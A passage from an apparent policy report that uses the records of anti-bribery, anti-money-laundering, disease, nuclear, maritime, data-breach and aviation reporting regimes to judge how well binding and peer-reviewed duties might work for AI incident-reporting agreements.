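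Drago Kos, who chaired the group that runs the reviews, acknowledged that members are sovereign states, so "we cannot literally force them to do anything". He also said that a country that cares little about its image may not do much. Jensen and Malesky (2017) quote him in *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*, their study of whether the reviews worked.

### Britain and the BAE Systems case

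The best-known dispute over Article 5 concerns BAE Systems, Britain's largest arms manufacturer. The Serious Fraud Office was investigating whether the company had bribed Saudi officials to secure a series of huge arms contracts known as Al-Yamamah. It dropped the investigation in December 2006, after Saudi Arabia had threatened to stop cooperating on counter-terrorism and to abandon a purchase of British fighter aircraft. The government said it had acted for national security and denied that commercial interests played any part.

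Article 5 doesn't mention national security, but it does bar investigators and prosecutors from considering relations with another state. The two are hard to separate when an ally threatens to withhold intelligence. Campaigners challenged the decision to stop the investigation, and the High Court ruled it unlawful in April 2008. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reversed that ruling three months later. The head of the Serious Fraud Office had said he would have stopped the investigation even if Article 5 prohibited that, so the judges did not have to decide what the article meant.

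Pressure from abroad had more effect. The other parties to the convention publicly criticised both the decision and Britain's outdated bribery laws. American prosecutors brought their own case, and in 2010 BAE pleaded guilty to charges that included making false statements about its anti-bribery measures. It paid a $400 million fine. Parliament passed the Bribery Act the same year, and Jensen and Malesky say Britain's commitments under the convention were a strong motivation. The Act makes a company guilty of an offence if someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless the company can show it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Australia is considering the same approach for AI.

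Peer pressure helped to get Britain a much stronger law, though 13 years after the convention. But it did not revive the Saudi investigation, and the new law did not stop a future government from citing national security again. A state could give the same reason for protecting almost any leading AI developer.

### Who enforces the convention

By the end of 2024, the parties had sanctioned at least 752 individuals and 315 companies for foreign bribery in criminal proceedings, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights on how the world's largest economies are combatting international corruption* (2026). They had also imposed 201 administrative and civil sanctions. Sixteen of the 46 parties had never reported a sanction of any kind.

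A small number of countries did most of this enforcement. The table gives OECD figures on criminal sanctions up to the end of 2021 for some of the larger exporters.

| Country | Share of world exports | Individuals sanctioned | Companies sanctioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.0% | 122 | 155 |
| Germany | 7.3% | 354 | 12 |
| Japan | 3.3% | 13 | 2 |
| France | 3.2% | 23 | 23 |
| United Kingdom | 3.1% | 25 | 16 |
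| South Korea | 2.7% | 25 | 9 |
| Ireland | 2.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Switzerland | 2.1% | 14 | 12 |
| Mexico | 1.9% | 0 | 0 |
| All 44 parties at the time | 64% | 687 | 264 |

The United States accounted for 59% of the companies sanctioned in foreign bribery cases. Germany accounted for just over half of the individuals, but its count includes people whose cases prosecutors closed in return for a payment, and some people sanctioned for related offences rather than bribery itself. Ireland and Mexico each export about as much as Switzerland and had sanctioned nobody.

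The peer reviews suggest that a country's lack of foreign bribery cases does not simply mean its exporters are honest. Belgium's compliance is mostly on paper, even though it is a rich country with working courts. Since its 2013 review, it has extended its time limits for bribery cases, widened corporate liability and protected whistleblowers. Over the same period, it convicted five individuals and sanctioned no companies, according to Belga News Agency's *OECD: Belgium must strengthen fight against foreign bribery*.

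The parties sanctioned about 17 companies a year from 2022 to 2024, up from around 12 a year before that. The OECD attributes the rise largely to settlements that avoid a trial. But new criminal sanctions against individuals have fallen since 2021, from roughly 30 a year to 22.

### How one strong enforcer moved the others

American prosecutors also pursued foreign companies, which can fall under the FCPA if, for instance, they sell shares in the United States. Kaczmarek and Newman (2011), in *The Long Arm of the Law*, found that a country became much more likely to enforce its own foreign-bribery law after American authorities had acted against one of its companies or citizens.

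Two explanations are plausible. A government may prefer to punish its own company, and collect the fine, before the United States does. An American case also gives local prosecutors evidence they would have struggled to gather themselves. The study can't fully rule out a third possibility, that American prosecutors targeted companies from countries where enforcement was already about to increase.

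The convention also influenced American enforcement. A country that prosecutes only its own exporters for bribery puts them at a disadvantage to foreign rivals. Brewster (2020) argues that the convention removed this problem by making the ban on bribery a shared legal principle, which made it legitimate for the United States to prosecute foreign companies as well. Enforcement then expanded greatly, and by 2020 foreign companies had received seven of the ten largest FCPA penalties. If Brewster is right, a treaty can allow a willing state to enforce more, so an assessment of its effects should not look only at whether it makes reluctant states enforce.

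Authorities in one very large market wanted to enforce the convention, and an AI agreement would need something similar. The EU is the obvious candidate, but its AI Office has not yet shown that it would impose a penalty large enough to make another government act.

### Counting bribes in Vietnam

Sanctions measure what governments do. To learn whether companies bribe less, researchers have to get them to admit to a crime, and the convention makes admitting it riskier. If companies report fewer bribes after their country joins, they may be paying fewer or lying about them more often.

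Jensen and Malesky avoided this problem with a list experiment, part of a yearly survey of foreign companies in Vietnam. They randomly split the companies into two groups. One group saw a list of three harmless things a company might do to get its business licence, such as hiring a local law firm. The other saw the same list plus a fourth item, paying an informal charge to speed things up. Each company reported only how many of the things it had done, so an answer of "two" did not show whether it had paid the charge.

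The lists were assigned at random, so the two groups should have done the harmless activities equally often, and any difference in their averages must come from the bribes. The group with the short list averaged 1.629 activities and the group with the long list averaged 1.882. The difference of 0.253 means that about 25% of companies had paid a bribe.

Indirect questions about bribes were necessary. When companies were asked directly, the share from member countries that refused to answer rose from 26% to 33% after Phase 3 of the peer reviews began. A survey with only direct questions would have recorded some of those refusals as a fall in bribery.

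Jensen and Malesky then compared companies that had entered Vietnam before 2010 with those that entered later. Among companies from member countries, the share that bribed fell from 30% to about 22%. Among companies from countries outside the convention, it rose from 21% to nearly 27%. Member companies therefore improved by about 14 percentage points relative to the others, or 19 points after adjusting for industry, size and ownership. When Jensen and Malesky also controlled for each home country's wealth, population and level of democracy, the effect was smaller and statistically uncertain. They set that result aside because those characteristics overlap too much with membership to separate the two.

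Selection is less of a worry here than in most treaty research, partly because Taiwan's dispute with China keeps it out of most international organisations. Its absence from the convention is therefore weak evidence of how its government views bribery. When the comparison was limited to companies from Japan and South Korea (members) and from Taiwan and Singapore (not members), the relative improvement was still about 21 points.

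That comparison also helps to separate the effect of peer review from the effect of prosecution, because Japan and South Korea brought almost no cases against their companies in Vietnam or anywhere else during Phase 3. According to Jensen and Malesky, bribery fell among companies from the few countries that prosecuted actively. Companies from lax member countries did not bribe less than before, but they also did not bribe more, as companies from non-member countries did, perhaps because they feared that a public report would name them. Peer review alone may have stopped conduct from getting worse, but improvement required prosecution. This is somewhat better news for AI agreements without penalties than the finding by Hoffman and colleagues that oversight and transparency made no measurable difference.

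The experiment could count only bribes that companies paid themselves. Hiring a local firm to handle the licence was one of the harmless activities on both lists, but such firms sometimes pay the bribe and hide it in their bill. If Phase 3 led companies to pay through middlemen, part of the apparent improvement was a switch from direct to indirect bribery. The survey also covered kickbacks on government contracts, but only for the past year, so the researchers could not compare payments before and after 2010.

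### When competitors outside the treaty take over

Jensen and Malesky had not expected companies from outside the convention to bribe more. Chapman, Jensen and colleagues (2021) proposed an explanation they call regulatory leakage, in which rules that restrain some companies encourage others to do what the rules forbid. Suppose three companies are competing for a licence and all are willing to bribe. If the convention makes two of them stop, the third company's bribe is more likely to succeed, so it has more reason to pay one. In their model, this incentive is strongest for inefficient companies that could not win honestly.

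Chapman and colleagues tested some of the model's predictions in Vietnam. After Phase 3 began, the share of new companies and capital from countries that enforced the convention fell, while the share from non-members and lax members rose. Companies from the enforcing countries were also more likely to hide bribes by subcontracting to Vietnamese businesses, which makes the blind spot in the earlier experiment look more serious. According to the Duke Center for International Development's *Did OECD Anti-Bribery Convention Increase Bribery*, bribery rose enough among outsiders to offset the reduction among members. Jensen and Malesky were more cautious in their own summary for general readers, calling the overall effect on global bribery an open question.

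Vietnam is one country, and competition between members and outsiders is unusually strong there. In *Unpacking Compliance and “Leakages” in International Regimes*, Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2026) started with a worldwide database of 1,445 alleged cases of cross-border bribery from 2000 to 2019. They used only the 658 cases that first came to light outside the company's home country, because otherwise a government that began prosecuting its own exporters would have appeared to have more corrupt companies.

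After a country entered Phase 3, its companies' bribery fell relative to that of companies from countries that had not. The effect became consistent only after about four years, which is plausible because bribery takes time to investigate and stop. Phase 2, which concentrated on the legal texts, had no visible effect. Over the same period, member countries' enforcement rose from 259 cases in 2005–2009 to 641 in 2010–2014.

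A relative fall could mean that members bribed less, that outsiders bribed more, or both. To separate these, Crippa and colleagues divided markets into thirds by how strongly companies under Phase 3 (members) competed there with companies that were not (outsiders). Where there was little competition, outsiders had no reason to change, so the whole effect should come from members. With outsiders' average rate of bribery cases set to 100, members' rate fell relative to outsiders' by 100 in the least competitive third, 143 in the middle third and 286 in the most competitive third. If members cut their bribery by 100 everywhere, outsiders increased theirs by 43 in the middle third and by 186 in the most competitive third, where total bribery would have risen.

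That last step assumes that members cut their bribery equally everywhere. If they cut it more where competition was strong, the leakage was smaller. Cases are also so rare for any one pair of countries that the size of the estimates is less trustworthy than their direction. But the direction matches the evidence from Vietnam, and this is the most worrying result in this field for supporters of an AI agreement that leaves out a major host state.

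How far the comparison with bribery applies to AI depends on the duty. When a company refuses to pay a bribe, a rival can pay it the same day. A developer that must delay a model for safety tests might likewise lose customers to a rival that need not, and the rival would have more reason to hurry. Reporting an incident causes the developer some embarrassment and may bring a fine, but it does not make a foreign rival more likely to hide its own incidents. Foreign rivals should therefore undermine an agreement limited to incident reports much less than one that slows development.

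### The American pause of 2025

In February 2025, President Trump paused most FCPA enforcement for 180 days. He also ordered the Attorney General to write new guidelines that would prioritise American interests and "American economic competitiveness with respect to other nations", according to Mondaq's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026). The United States therefore adopted as policy a consideration that Article 5 excludes.

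The guidelines came in June 2025 and effectively ended the pause. New cases now need approval from a senior official. Prosecutors are to favour those that involve drug cartels, national security, or harm to identifiable American companies, as Mondaq's *A Guide For Foreign Companies After FCPA Pause* explains. Considering whether bribery hurt an American company seems hard to square with Article 5's requirement to ignore the national economic interest. An American official could reply that every country sets priorities and that Article 5 concerns individual cases, but prosecutors are to consider this harm case by case. The guidelines also undo the neutrality that Brewster thought had made American enforcement acceptable to others.

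Few companies have faced enforcement since. In 2025 the Justice Department settled with two companies and indicted a third. It declined to prosecute one of the two, the insurer Liberty Mutual, which had paid about $1.47 million in bribes in India through a subsidiary. McBride (2026), in *The State Of FCPA Enforcement*, found that by July the department had listed one corporate enforcement action for 2026, against Scoular over bribes to Mexican officials, and another decision not to prosecute. By the OECD's count, the department had sanctioned almost seven companies a year from 1999 to 2021. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which brings civil cases, opened no new ones in 2025 or the first part of 2026.

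Prosecutors still pursue individuals. In October 2026 a former sales manager at the aircraft-maintenance company BizJet pleaded guilty, 14 years after the company settled (Morrison Foerster, *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026*, 2026).

Other parties have done more. British, French and Swiss prosecutors set up a joint task force in March 2025. In 2026 Britain's Serious Fraud Office reached its first settlement of this kind with a company in several years, and the EU adopted a new anti-corruption directive, according to the summer edition of Mondaq's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights*. Australian and Brazilian authorities resolved long-running foreign-bribery investigations. Safwat (2026), in *Anticorruption Enforcement And The FCPA*, describes foreign authorities as increasingly assertive in filling the gaps. Carrier and Carothers (2026), in *The Startling Reversal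 of U.S. Global Anti-Corruption Policy*, see some resilience in the United States and abroad, though they think the administration is erasing earlier gains. Indonesia, Mauritius and Thailand formally asked to join in 2025.

By 2021, the United States had sanctioned 155 companies and the other parties together had sanctioned 109. If American enforcement stopped completely, the other parties would have to sanction companies about 2.4 times as often to keep the total the same. It is too early to judge whether they will, because investigations that began in 2025 will take years to produce results.

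The episode qualifies the argument that a treaty protects rules from a change of government. The FCPA remains in force and the United States is still a party to the convention, but enforcement, which the convention leaves to each country, changed within weeks of a new president taking office.

### Money-laundering standards without a treaty

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, writes the main international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its 40 recommendations cover, among other things, what states should criminalise, how banks should check their customers, and when banks must report a suspicious transaction. The recommendations are not a treaty, yet more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to them, over four times as many as have joined the Anti-Bribery Convention.

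Assessors from other governments and international bodies give each country two sets of scores. The technical compliance scores show whether the required laws and institutions exist. The effectiveness scores cover 11 outcomes, such as whether supervisors make banks manage their risks and whether prosecutors convict money launderers. Few other international regimes measure the gap between law and practice so directly.

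Countries have implemented the FATF's standards much more widely than they have made them effective in the private sector. The FATF's *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022) found that 76% of countries had satisfactorily implemented the 40 recommendations, up from 36% in 2012. But of the 120 countries assessed for effectiveness, 97% scored only low or moderate on preventing money laundering and terrorist financing in the private sector.

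The two figures are not perfectly comparable, since the first covers all the recommendations and the second covers only one outcome. Countries can also have their technical scores raised between full assessments once they pass a missing law, whereas effectiveness scores usually don't change until the next full assessment. Some of the gap therefore comes from delayed scoring, but the delay would have to be very long to explain why nearly every country fell short.

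### Why states passed the laws

The FATF cannot impose fines, but it publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses, and much of the pressure on those countries comes from banks. A bank in London or New York that handles a payment from a listed country may have to make extra checks, and may decide the business is no longer worth the trouble. The listed country then pays more for finance or loses access to some of it, even if no foreign government imposes sanctions.

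Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, studied the listing procedure that the FATF adopted in 2010. Listed countries were quicker than others to adopt laws against terrorist financing that met the standards, and the effect was stronger for countries more closely tied to international markets. Selection is again a concern, because the FATF lists countries with weak laws, which have the most room to improve. But the stronger effect in countries with closer market ties is what one would expect if pressure from banks and investors led countries to change their laws.

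This pressure deals with holdouts better than the Anti-Bribery Convention does. A state that ignores the FATF makes business harder for its own banks, whereas research on leakage suggests that staying out of the convention may even help a state's companies win contracts. In the earlier game, a lax state would face a penalty even when its neighbours are lax too, provided that the banks it depends on take the list seriously.

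Morse's result, however, is about legislation. A country can get off the list sooner by passing a law than by training hundreds of investigators, and outsiders can check the law more easily. Listing decisions take some account of whether a country applies its laws, but the effectiveness scores suggest that the pressure has changed laws much more than it has changed supervision.

Public listing has also worked better on some countries than on others. Turkey and South Africa, both members of the G20, have been on the list of countries under increased monitoring. In 2016 the United States received the lowest possible rating for its rules on identifying who really owns a company, but it did not go on the list. Even if it had, foreign banks could hardly have avoided the country whose currency they use for most international payments. Any public list of states that are lax about AI would face this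 difficulty from the start, because the states with the most developers to supervise are also those that other states would find hardest to cut off.

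## Whether binding duties to report produce reports

A duty to report depends on whoever has the most to lose from the news, whereas a foreign prosecutor can find out about a bribe without the briber's help. Binding rules require governments to report disease outbreaks and nuclear accidents to each other, and require companies and their staff to report shipwrecks, stolen data and near-collisions in the air to regulators. In several of these fields, researchers have estimated how many of the required reports are never made.

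### The 24-hour rule for outbreaks

The International Health Regulations bind 197 parties, including the United States and Russia, according to KJZZ's *Did Russia play by the rules in reporting lab worker's death?* (2026). A country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of an event that could become an international health emergency. It must always report some diseases, such as smallpox or a new type of influenza. For most others, officials ask whether the impact is serious, whether the event is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it might lead other countries to restrict travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify the WHO.

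The 24 hours start once the country has finished this assessment, so a government judges its own case first, much as an AI developer does under the EU and Californian rules.

The older version of the regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. When SARS, a new and deadly respiratory disease, appeared in China in November 2002, no international rule required China to report it. According to *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags*, China told WHO on 11 February 2003 about an outbreak that it later dated to 16 November, 87 days earlier. That was three days longer than OpenAI took to report the Medicare intrusion. SARS reached 29 countries. States then replaced the list of diseases with the checklist, which can cover a disease nobody has seen before, and let WHO question governments about press reports of outbreaks. The new version took effect in June 2007.

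Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues (2016), in *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, measured the delays in 347 outbreaks. The median outbreak took 20 days to discover and 32 days to become public. After June 2007, an undiscovered outbreak was 84% more likely to be discovered on any given day than before. The improvement in the time to public communication was too small to distinguish from chance.

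Even the faster discovery may not be an effect of the regulations. When Kluberg and colleagues split the data at other dates, they found the largest improvement around June 2005, two years before the rules took effect. States had adopted the text a month earlier, and some may have started preparing at once. But reactions to SARS would explain the timing just as well.

The figures also allow a rough comparison of how long different governments kept quiet about outbreaks after someone discovered them. Kluberg and colleagues grouped outbreaks by how democratic the country was. The last column below is the difference between the two medians, which only approximates the typical gap.

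| Level of democracy | Median days to discovery | Median days to public communication | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest quarter | 17 | 23 | 6 |
| Second quarter | 23.5 | 32 | 8.5 |
| Third quarter | 35 | 47 | 12 |
| Lowest quarter | 10 | 32.5 | 22.5 |

The least democratic countries discovered outbreaks fastest but then took longest to make them public. Kluberg and colleagues saw no noteworthy trend by level of democracy, and the margins of error are wide. Still, a shortage of laboratories or doctors can't easily explain fast discovery followed by a long delay. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* is also consistent with governments choosing to stay silent, since they have less to gain from silence when journalists will probably publish the news anyway.

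Some evidence favours the regulations. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* compared official WHO reports with those on ProMED-mail, an informal alert service, and linked adoption of the new rules to a smaller gap between the two. However, it warns that a sharp fall in the gap in 2003 may have distorted the results. Neither study includes outbreaks that governments successfully concealed.

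### A death in Irkutsk

Kluberg and colleagues left out single cases and laboratory accidents. In a suspected example of both, an employee of a plague research institute in the Siberian city of Irkutsk died on 2 October 2026 after three days in hospital with severe pneumonia. Russia did not notify WHO, which learned of the death from media reports (WHO, *Pneumonia of undetermined etiology*, 2026).

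WHO asked Russia for information the next day. The regulations gave Russia 24 hours to respond, according to The Korea Times' *Russia tells WHO there are no plague cases in Siberian city* (2026). Moscow first told WHO that it was investigating whether plague had killed her. On 6 October, it officially answered that the city had no cases of plague. It had quarantined about 200 of her contacts.

It is hard to establish whether Russia broke the rules by not notifying. Officials must go through the checklist for pneumonic plague. But if they did and decided that the event did not qualify, they had no duty to notify, and outsiders cannot check that decision without knowing what killed her. Russia later told WHO that she had tested negative for the dangerous pathogens it looked for. WHO still had no confirmed diagnosis when it published its notice on 10 October. Judy Twigg, a specialist on Russia,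 points out in Think Global Health's *Russia's Suspected Plague Incident and the Limits of Disease Reporting* (2026) that if an accident in the laboratory was the cause, no international instrument obliges Russia to say so.

WHO cannot compel a country to answer. It asked Russia for more details five times and got the same public statement back, according to *The Russian Federation refused to disclose data to the WHO* (2026), the Ukrainian agency UNN's summary of reporting by The Wall Street Journal.

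The regulations had some effect. They gave WHO a legal right to request information and a named Russian office to contact, and WHO's public notice made clear that the diagnosis was missing. Lawrence Gostin, a health lawyer who directs a WHO centre, told NPR that legally the regulations are "the only thing that's holding Russia to account". But WHO needs staff to make these requests. Twigg notes that the United States, historically WHO's largest funder, completed its withdrawal in January 2026, and that WHO cut its planned budget by a fifth and began cutting the kind of staff who follow up such requests.

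### What a report costs the country that makes it

During the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic, WHO advised against travel and trade restrictions because they would not stop the virus, but 47 states imposed them. Worsnop (2016) argues in *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations* that governments used the restrictions to protect themselves politically at home.

A country that reports an outbreak must therefore expect to lose trade and visitors, whatever WHO advises. Worsnop (2017) argues in *Provoking Barriers* that all states would be safer if each reported quickly, but no state can credibly promise in advance to leave its borders open, so the country with the outbreak has a reason to hide it. The fourth question on the checklist makes this worse because an event that may lead to trade restrictions is more likely to require notification, so governments must report some of the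 events they would most like to conceal.

Data on how promptly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014 fit this account, since states reported late out of unwillingness as well as inability. In *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, field epidemiologists described political obstacles as well as shortages of staff, money and diagnostic tests. Training and equipment would help with the shortages, but would not persuade a government to report an outbreak that it already knows about and prefers to wait to disclose.

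A country that reports an outbreak may also benefit by receiving medical help, including vaccines, as Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014) point out in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*. The latest amendments to the regulations, in force since September 2025, rely partly on this incentive. As The Independent Panel's *The Amended International Health Regulations And INB* (2024) explains, they promise more funding and oblige WHO to help countries access health products. They also add clusters of severe respiratory disease of unknown cause to the events that countries must report, and they let WHO share information about a threat even when the country concerned won't cooperate.

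The amendments contain no penalty for failing to report, and states can opt out of them. The United States opted out in July 2025, according to Reuters' *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025), although the older text still binds it.

### Nuclear accidents

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union did not tell other countries about it until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had found radioactive contamination that did not come from their own reactors. Governments negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that summer, and it was in force by late October.

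The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a state to notify "forthwith" any country that an accident may affect. The state can do this directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The duty applies when released radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for radiological safety in another state. The convention sets no penalty for failing to notify.

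In late September and October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive isotope that does not occur naturally. The agency asked governments whether they knew of a source, and none reported an accident. Scientists who traced the air currents backwards concluded the release had probably come from the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear complex, Mayak. Russia's weather service confirmed high readings nearby, but the state nuclear company denied that its plants were responsible.

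The levels measured in Europe were too low to endanger anyone's health. So even if Mayak was the source, Russia could have argued that it had no duty to report because the release did not matter for safety in another state. The harm threshold in AI incident laws lets developers make a similar argument for not reporting.

Radioactivity is easy to detect and can often be traced, so this is an unusually favourable case for a reporting duty. The monitoring stations found the ruthenium without any notice, but Russia did not acknowledge a release. Other countries can detect that something has happened, but they may still depend on the responsible state to learn what it was.

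### The accidents missing from shipping records

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, sets global rules on reporting accidents at sea. Each ship's flag state, the country where it is registered, makes those rules compulsory. *Mapping accident reporting procedures in the maritime transportation sector* describes how reports pass from the crew and captain to the shipowner and then to the flag state. If anyone fails to pass the information on, the flag state's authority never hears of the accident.

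Researchers can estimate how many accidents are missing by comparing two lists that should contain the same events. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. Suppose that an authority's database has 60 accidents, an independent commercial database has 50, and 30 appear in both. The authority's records contain 30 of the 50 accidents in the commercial database, or 60%. If they also contain 60% of all accidents, the true total is 100, and 40 are missing from the authority's list. (These figures are invented.)

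The method assumes that being on one list does not make an accident more likely to be on the other. In practice, a big wreck gets onto both lists and a minor grounding may get onto neither. This inflates the overlap, so the method underestimates the number of missing accidents.

Hassel, Asbjornslett and Hole, in *Underreporting of maritime accidents to vessel accident databases*, applied several versions of this method to accidents from 2005 to 2009 and allowed for that overlap. They compared a commercial database with the records of Norway, Sweden, Denmark and several other countries. According to Sormunen, Hänninen and Kujala, they estimated that the Danish, Norwegian and Swedish authorities received reports of between 13% and 94% of accidents. The range is probably so wide because the estimates are uncertain and because reporting rates really differ. But even in these rich countries with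 competent administrations, the low end implies that an authority could be missing about seven accidents in eight.

Sormunen and colleagues cite an analysis of Norwegian tanker accidents from 1997 to 2008, which found that the Norwegian authority had records of at most 41% of them. Even accidents that are hard to overlook can be missing from a database. A submission to the IMO describes a comparison in which a commercial database listed 26 fires and explosions on Norwegian-flagged ships, while the Norwegian authority's database listed 50.

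So a binding international rule that each state enforced for itself produced very incomplete records, even where the state had plenty of capacity. The estimates don't show whether the records would have been even worse without the rule.

### The same 72 hours in thirty countries

Data protection allows a cleaner comparison between countries. Under the GDPR, a company that discovers a breach of personal data must tell the national regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. The GDPR is a regulation, so the same text applies throughout the EU. It also applies in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. If the same wording were enough to produce the same practice, companies in similar countries should report similar numbers of breaches.

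DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) collected the figures from national regulators for the year to 27 January 2026.

| Country | Breaches notified | Per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 39,773 | 223.8 |
| Denmark | 9,982 | 167.1 |
| Sweden | 8,765 | 82.8 |
| Germany | 34,467 | 41.0 |
| France | 9,335 | 13.7 |
| Belgium | 1,218 | 10.2 |
| Italy | 2,465 | 4.0 |
| Romania | 249 | 1.4 |

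The law firm had to extrapolate from part-year figures for several countries, including Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium and Italy, and some regulators have changed how they count. Neither problem could plausibly explain gaps this large.

Dutch organisations report 22 times as many breaches per head as Belgian ones, and Denmark reports twice as many as Sweden. The Netherlands and Belgium are neighbours with similar levels of wealth and internet use, so a more digital economy, with more data to lose, can't account for the difference between them. It may account for some of the difference between Denmark and Romania.

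The location of company headquarters explains some of the figures. A multinational usually reports to the regulator in the country where it has its main European office, which raises Ireland's figure (113 per 100,000) but does not explain the figures for Belgium or Italy.

Fear of fines does not seem to explain the differences in reporting rates either. Italy's regulator has imposed about €277 million in publicly known GDPR fines since 2018, twice Germany's total, but Italian organisations report only a tenth as many breaches per head as German ones. Many of the biggest European fines were for other failings, such as sending personal data abroad unlawfully, so companies may have learned little from them about the penalties for not reporting a breach.

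That leaves habit and interpretation as the most likely explanations. Dutch companies had to report breaches under a national law from 2016, more than two years before the GDPR applied, so many already had a reporting procedure. Companies and regulators also have to decide what counts as a risk to someone's rights, so a company that sends a letter to the wrong address may report it in one country but only apologize in another. Nobody knows the true number of breaches, so it is unclear whether the Dutch report trivial ones, the Italians conceal serious ones, or both.

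Regulators are also receiving more reports than they can easily handle. Notifications across the surveyed countries rose by 22% in a year, to 443 a day. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed limiting the duty to high-risk breaches, extending the deadline to 96 hours and creating a single EU reporting portal with a common form. The narrower duty would reduce trivial reports, but each company would still decide whether a breach was high-risk. A large company that reports no small breaches is probably not looking for them, so regulators would also lose one way of noticing companies that set the threshold too high.

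### Denmark's protected reports

Danish aviation is one of the few fields with figures from before and after a change in the consequences of reporting. In 1997, a freedom-of-information request forced the Danish aviation regulator to disclose the contents of reports from pilots and others. The regulator received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996, according to a talk by one of its directors, Christensen (2007), in *Learning from Incidents*.

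Parliament voted unanimously to change the law, and a new system began in August 2001. Reporting became compulsory and failing to report an offence. In return, the authorities could not prosecute people on the basis of their own reports or reveal who had made them. According to GAIN Working Group E, an international group of aviation safety specialists, a report had to arrive within 72 hours to qualify for this immunity, which did not cover accidents, sabotage or negligence caused by alcohol or drugs.

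In the first year of mandatory reporting in Denmark, air traffic controllers filed 980 reports, compared with 15 the year before. Pilots already reported more often, so their reports rose less, by over 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). The increase lasted, and Christensen gives an average of about 3,700 reports a year from all groups up to March 2007.

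Most of the controllers' new reports concerned minor events, but reports of serious events rose too. Reports of two aircraft coming closer together than the rules allow went from 15 to between 40 and 50. If such events happened about as often in both years, controllers had previously not reported roughly two-thirds of them.

These figures can't show how much of the increase came from the immunity, because the law also made reporting compulsory and confidential. Denmark's air traffic control company also added six investigators and recording specialists, electronic forms and briefings for all its controllers. The drop in 1998 is better evidence that confidentiality matters a great deal, because the change then was that reports had become public.

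The reports also led to fewer dangerous events, or at least fewer recorded ones. Early analysis found many possible runway incursions, in which an aircraft strays onto a runway. The authority traced these mainly to leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights, and began a safety campaign in autumn 2002. Recorded runway incursions in Danish private aviation rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 in 2006. Pilots could have started hiding incursions again, but the total number of reports stayed high, so a real improvement is more likely.

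The drawback of confidentiality is that Danes can read only anonymised summaries. An AI regulator that kept every report secret might hear more from developers, but a foreign government whose website an AI agent had entered would still need to be told.

### Honest error and gross negligence

The EU adopted a similar system in 2003 and strengthened it with Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others must report listed safety events within 72 hours, and their employers then have another 72 hours to inform the authority. Employers may not punish staff for what they report. Member states may not bring proceedings over an unintentional breach of the law they learned of only through a report.

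The protection does not cover deliberate wrongdoing. It also does not apply when someone plainly disregards an obvious risk, falls far short of the care their job requires, and so causes foreseeable damage or seriously endangers aviation. For example, the regulation should protect a controller who mishears a pilot during a busy shift and clears an aircraft onto an occupied runway, but not one who switches off a collision alarm to watch a film.

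Aviation specialists use a substitution test for cases in between. According to GAIN Working Group E, investigators ask whether a colleague with similar training would probably have done the same in those circumstances. If so, blaming the individual serves little purpose, and the fault probably lies with the procedure or the equipment.

National prosecutors remain the weak point, because the regulation leaves national criminal law in place. The problem predates the regulation. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, warned that unwarranted prosecutions produce a "don't get caught" culture with few reports, according to Moxon, a journalist who covered a workshop on the subject. Later, after fatal accidents in 2001 and 2002 led to harsh treatment of individuals, it threatened to name and shame states that were making no progress. FlightGlobal's *Eurocontrol wants to spread an open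 incident reporting system across Europe* identified national judiciaries, not the aviation industry, as the obstacle. Hudson, in *Drawing the Line*, adds that people may fear being prosecuted for negligence they reported themselves. So even in the EU's best-developed reporting system, how safe people feel to report depends partly on how their own country chooses to enforce its laws.

### Punishing silence instead of the event

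The opposing view is that protection from punishment goes too far, because people take more care when carelessness has consequences. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, which GAIN Working Group E quotes, says the prospect of punishment gives people "an additional motive to take care before acting". This argument is stronger for companies than for air traffic controllers, because a controller does not choose to mishear a pilot, while a company decides months in advance how many people will monitor its systems, and a possible fine can affect that decision.

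Companies also have less reason than individuals to report out of professional pride, and voluntary reporting gives them time to prepare their public statements first. For example, 84 days passed before Australia heard about the Medicare intrusion. In shipping, the US Coast Guard's database has far more incidents than comparable databases, possibly because American authorities have fined ships for failing to report. Danish law also made failure to report an offence.

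The two views are compatible if the law treats an incident and the failure to report it separately. Suppose a safety failure carries a fine of €10 million, and a regulator has a 20% chance of discovering it if the company says nothing. Silence then has an expected cost of €2 million, while reporting costs €10 million, so the company stays silent. A separate fine for concealment would have to exceed €40 million to make reporting cheaper. If the law instead cuts the fine for the failure to €1 million for companies that report promptly, reporting is cheaper even without a fine for concealment.

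When discovery is less likely, the company needs both protection and the threat of punishment. At a 5% chance, silence has an expected cost of only €500,000, so the reduced fine of €1 million is not enough by itself. Adding a concealment fine of more than €10 million makes reporting the cheaper choice. Without the reduced fine, the concealment fine would have to exceed €190 million. (All these amounts are invented.)

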